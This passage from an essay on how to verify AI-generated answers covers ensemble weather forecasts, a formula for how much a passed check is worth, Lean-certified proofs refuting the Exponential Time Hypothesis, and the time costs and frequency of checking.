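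Rathkopf's other example is SEEDS, a weather model. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly, so forecasters run many forecasts from slightly different starting points. This takes a lot of computing, so SEEDS starts from a few conventional forecasts and generates many more weather maps, typically 512.

Some of these maps may be physically impossible. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a column of warm air must be taller to produce the same drop in pressure. A generated map might combine temperatures and pressures that break this rule. There are too many possible inconsistencies to test for them all, and the developers say they can't rule out hallucinations in single maps. But forecasters use all 512 maps together. If ten wrongly showed rain, the estimated chance of rain would rise by about two percentage points. If a shared flaw put false rain in 200 maps, the forecast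 would be badly wrong, so the method works only if hallucinations are rare and not too correlated. The developers also corrected for biases and compared the resulting probabilities with past weather they had held back from training.

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that AI only suggests hypotheses, which scientists should believe after experiments confirm them. Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are hard to separate, since scientists also judge which predictions are reliable enough to build on. AlphaFold also makes far more predictions than laboratories can test, so scientists have to decide which untested ones to believe.

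Like Goldman, Rathkopf doesn't require users to know that the process is reliable, but the people who build the workflow do need to know a lot about the subject. AlphaFold's developers already knew what disordered regions look like, and meteorologists know which combinations of temperature and pressure are possible. The family historian has no similar theory for working out whether a village priest took office in 1743 or 1744, and so needs a record of that event, such as the parish register.

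### How much a passed check is worth

The value of a check depends on how it treats false answers as well as true ones. Let a be the share of answers that are true before the check, s the share of true answers that pass it, and f the share of false answers that pass it. The share of passing answers that are true is then

as / (as + (1 − a)f)

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a check passes 95% of its true answers. If the check passes only 5% of the false ones, the result is

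0.76 / (0.76 + 0.01) = 98.7%

If it passes 60% of the false ones, the result is

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.12) = 86.4%

The weaker check might be another language model that makes many of the same mistakes. The stronger one is closer to an independent check, meaning a test whose errors have different causes from those of the system that gave the answer. Iizuka's formula for a discerning user is the special case in which the user judges true and false answers equally well.

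If a check passes true and false answers equally often, passing it is no evidence that an answer is true. The lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court cases were real used a check much like this. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes a more recent example from IatroBench, a medical benchmark. A language model judged whether chatbots' replies could harm patients by withholding help they needed. It found no such harm in 73% of the replies that a physician had rated harmful, and its agreement with the physician was barely better than chance.

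The formula also shows why difficult questions need stricter checks. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the open mathematical problems it was given. Suppose a system offers a proof for every such problem and 10% of the proofs are correct. If a reviewer passed 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the faulty ones, only 68% of the approved proofs would be correct. If the reviewer passed only one in a million faulty proofs, practically all the approved proofs would be correct.

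For a reliabilist, 98.7% may be enough for a justified belief and, if nothing else is wrong, for knowledge. Someone who requires a safe belief will also ask whether a false answer could easily have passed the check on this occasion. If the answer was checked against a catalogue, two separate sources would have to give the same wrong date, whereas if it was checked against a similar model, a single misconception in the training text could mislead both models.

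### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest checks. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets them all. With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

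Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the running time of OpenAI's method. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O allows for a constant multiple. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn however small c is. That contradicts the hypothesis.

OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. When OpenAI published another proof, about the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". In the formula, f is close to zero, so people can gain knowledge of a theorem even from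 a model that usually fails.

But Lean checks only the formal statement, and someone has to check that it means what readers think it means. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He finds that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than OpenAI's paper gives. The machine-checked version is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, but a reader who cites the paper's exact running time is relying on a part of the argument that Lean did not check.

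Anthropic published its own refutation, which also has a Lean proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's statement that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. Lean checks the steps regardless of who wrote them, so the use of copies is less of a problem than the headline suggests. It is more of a problem when checking that the Lean proof matches the printed one, a comparison AI models also made. Copies of one model could overlook the same discrepancy, so a human reader adds more to that comparison than another copy would.

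A correct theorem can also lead people to false conclusions. Someone who hears about a faster method for 3-SAT might expect faster software. Szeider calculated that the method in OpenAI's paper tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow and Gasarch add that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis. Those results have lost their support, but they may still be true.

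Checking a proof also doesn't give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The page for Anthropic's paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". The same can happen with human proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad, then having nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. He had good reason to believe the theorem, but lacked what Hila calls reflective knowledge.

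Writing a proof in Lean can take a great deal of work. In *Complexity and Lean*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe a step that is very complicated to formalise, though it seemed so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier explanation. The step is that a computer can quickly carry out a certain combination of simple operations. AI now does much of this work. In *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing about 100,000 lines for each original page. Lean can check these lines, so nobody needs to read them all, but people do need to read the final statement and the definitions it uses.

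### Ciphers, programs, enzymes and advice

Few answers come with a check as strict as Lean. The table compares several kinds by what it takes to check them.

| Answer | Check | Typical effort | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deciphered letter | Apply the key to the whole text | Minutes | Names and rare code words |
| A computer program | Run it on test cases | Seconds to hours | Cases nobody tested |
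| The function of a new enzyme | Laboratory experiments | Months or more | Its role outside the laboratory |
| Personal advice | Check its facts and ask people who know the situation | Varies | Whether another choice would have been better |

Suppose a model deciphers an old message in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, and nearly all of them produce gibberish. A standard estimate from Claude Shannon's theory of ciphers is that about 28 letters of English text are usually enough to rule out all but one key. If a key turns several hundred letters into a coherent message, it is almost certainly right. A person can test the key in minutes, even though finding it might have taken years.

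The reader must apply the key, though, because a language model can write a convincing eighteenth-century letter without deciphering anything. Many old ciphers use special symbols for names. If the symbol for a general occurs only once, several generals might fit the sentence equally well, and the model's choice remains a guess even if the rest of the letter is correct.

Tests of a computer program also take little effort, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to try. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen tests will miss the fault about 37% of the time, and 300 tests will miss it about 5% of the time. Real tests are rarely random, and a model that omitted an unusual case from the program may also omit it from the tests. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* cites a 2025 study by Tambon and colleagues that found 35% of the AI-written code less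 robust than human code. Over 90% of the weaknesses came from missing checks for particular conditions, a kind of fault that ordinary tests tend to miss.

Some parts of a scientific discovery may be easy to check and others very hard. Suppose an AI system searches DNA databases and reports an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend against viruses and biologists use to edit genes. A biologist can open the databases, confirm that the sequences exist and measure the resemblance with standard software. To find out what the enzymes do, someone has to make them and run experiments. Until then, people may know that the system exists and resembles CRISPR, but not that it works like CRISPR. Rathkopf's requirement applies here too, because nobody can build a dependable filter for guesses about the enzymes' function without established knowledge of what such enzymes do.

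Checks are weakest for personal advice. If a chatbot tells a man to leave his job, he can read his contract to verify what it said about his notice period, but he can't verify the recommendation that way. Even if he leaves and is happy, he won't know how he would have felt had he stayed. A friend's opinion is only partly independent, because the friend may have heard the same one-sided account of his boss that he gave the chatbot. The advice may also depend on his values, in which case there may be no fact to check.

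### Giving the model the facts

Another approach is to change the request so that the answer is easier to check. In *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose that scientists use language models only to convert accurate material from one form to another. For example, a scientist might give a model a list of verified facts to summarize, or data and a request for code that graphs it. The user can then compare the output with the input and look for anything the model added.

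In their example, from October 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Its answer wrongly stated that organisations need explicit consent to process personal data. They then gave it a list of facts based on guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and asked it to summarise those. This time the answer correctly described consent as one of several possible legal grounds. This pair of answers from an old model illustrates how the method works but can't show how much it helps on average.

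Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that models can still introduce errors. If the user doesn't supply the documentation for an obscure software library, a model writing code for it may call functions that don't exist. A summary can also mislead by leaving out an exception, and a reader who looks only for added claims won't notice the omission.

A more basic limit of the proposal is that the user must already have an accurate source. If Nadia has a catalogue entry that dates the Mona Lisa, she doesn't need the chatbot to tell her the date. The method is more useful for a long document that she would struggle to read, such as a pension contract, but the same difficulty makes the summary harder to compare with the original. The proposal would also rule out asking a model for a new proof or the key to a cipher, even though people can check both very well. Supplying the facts is a good rule when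 the user has no other way to check an answer, but where the answer came from matters less when a strong check exists.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A check is worth making for its own sake if an error would be serious. But people often use AI to save time, and checking can cancel the saving. Let u be the time it takes to find an answer without AI, q the time it takes to ask the AI, k the time it takes to check the reply, and r the share of replies that fail the check. If the user starts again without AI after each failure, the average time is

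q + k + ru

Using the AI saves time on average only when q + k, the time spent asking and checking, is less than (1 − r)u, where r is the share of replies that fail the check and u is the time unaided work would take. In the earlier example with the stricter check, 23% of replies fail, so asking and checking must together take less than 77% of the time unaided work would take.

Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to research a question unaided, and a chatbot takes two minutes to produce a memo with ten citations. If each citation takes five minutes to check, the average time is 2 + 50 + 14, or 66 minutes, which is longer than working without the chatbot. If each takes three minutes, the average falls to 46 minutes. For Nadia, looking in the catalogue takes the same time whether she does it before or after asking the chatbot, so asking first can only make her search longer. For a mathematician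 who has spent years on an unsolved problem, even a month of checking could be worthwhile.

The time a check takes also depends on the kind of error. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a study by Magesh and colleagues in which three AI legal research tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries tested. Some answers cited sources that did not exist, which a lawyer could discover quickly with a database search. Others cited a real case that did not support the claim. To catch that, a lawyer has to read the passage, decide whether it is part of the binding ruling, and find out whether it is still good law.

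A workflow can let many users rely on the same check. AlphaFold's developers tested their confidence scores once, and every biologist who uses the scores benefits. Similarly, later readers of a proof in Lean don't have to check each step themselves. A chatbot company could run similar tests, but the results would help a particular user only if the tests covered questions like hers and the model had not changed since.

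### How often do people check?

There seem to be few good figures on how often people check AI answers in daily life, and the evidence, mostly indirect, is not encouraging. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, showing people uncertainty scores made them check less. The lawyers who filed invented cases in court had a professional duty to check them. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest one reason people might stop checking. If a model is right about things that are easy to verify, users may come to accept what it says about things that are hard to verify.

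A strict check does little for someone who rarely uses it. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time and the check passes 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones. If a person checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, and believes the other nine, 81.5% of their resulting beliefs will be true. Checking half of the answers raises that to 88%. If the product ran the weaker check on every answer and withheld those that failed, 86.4% of users' resulting beliefs would be true even if they never checked anything.
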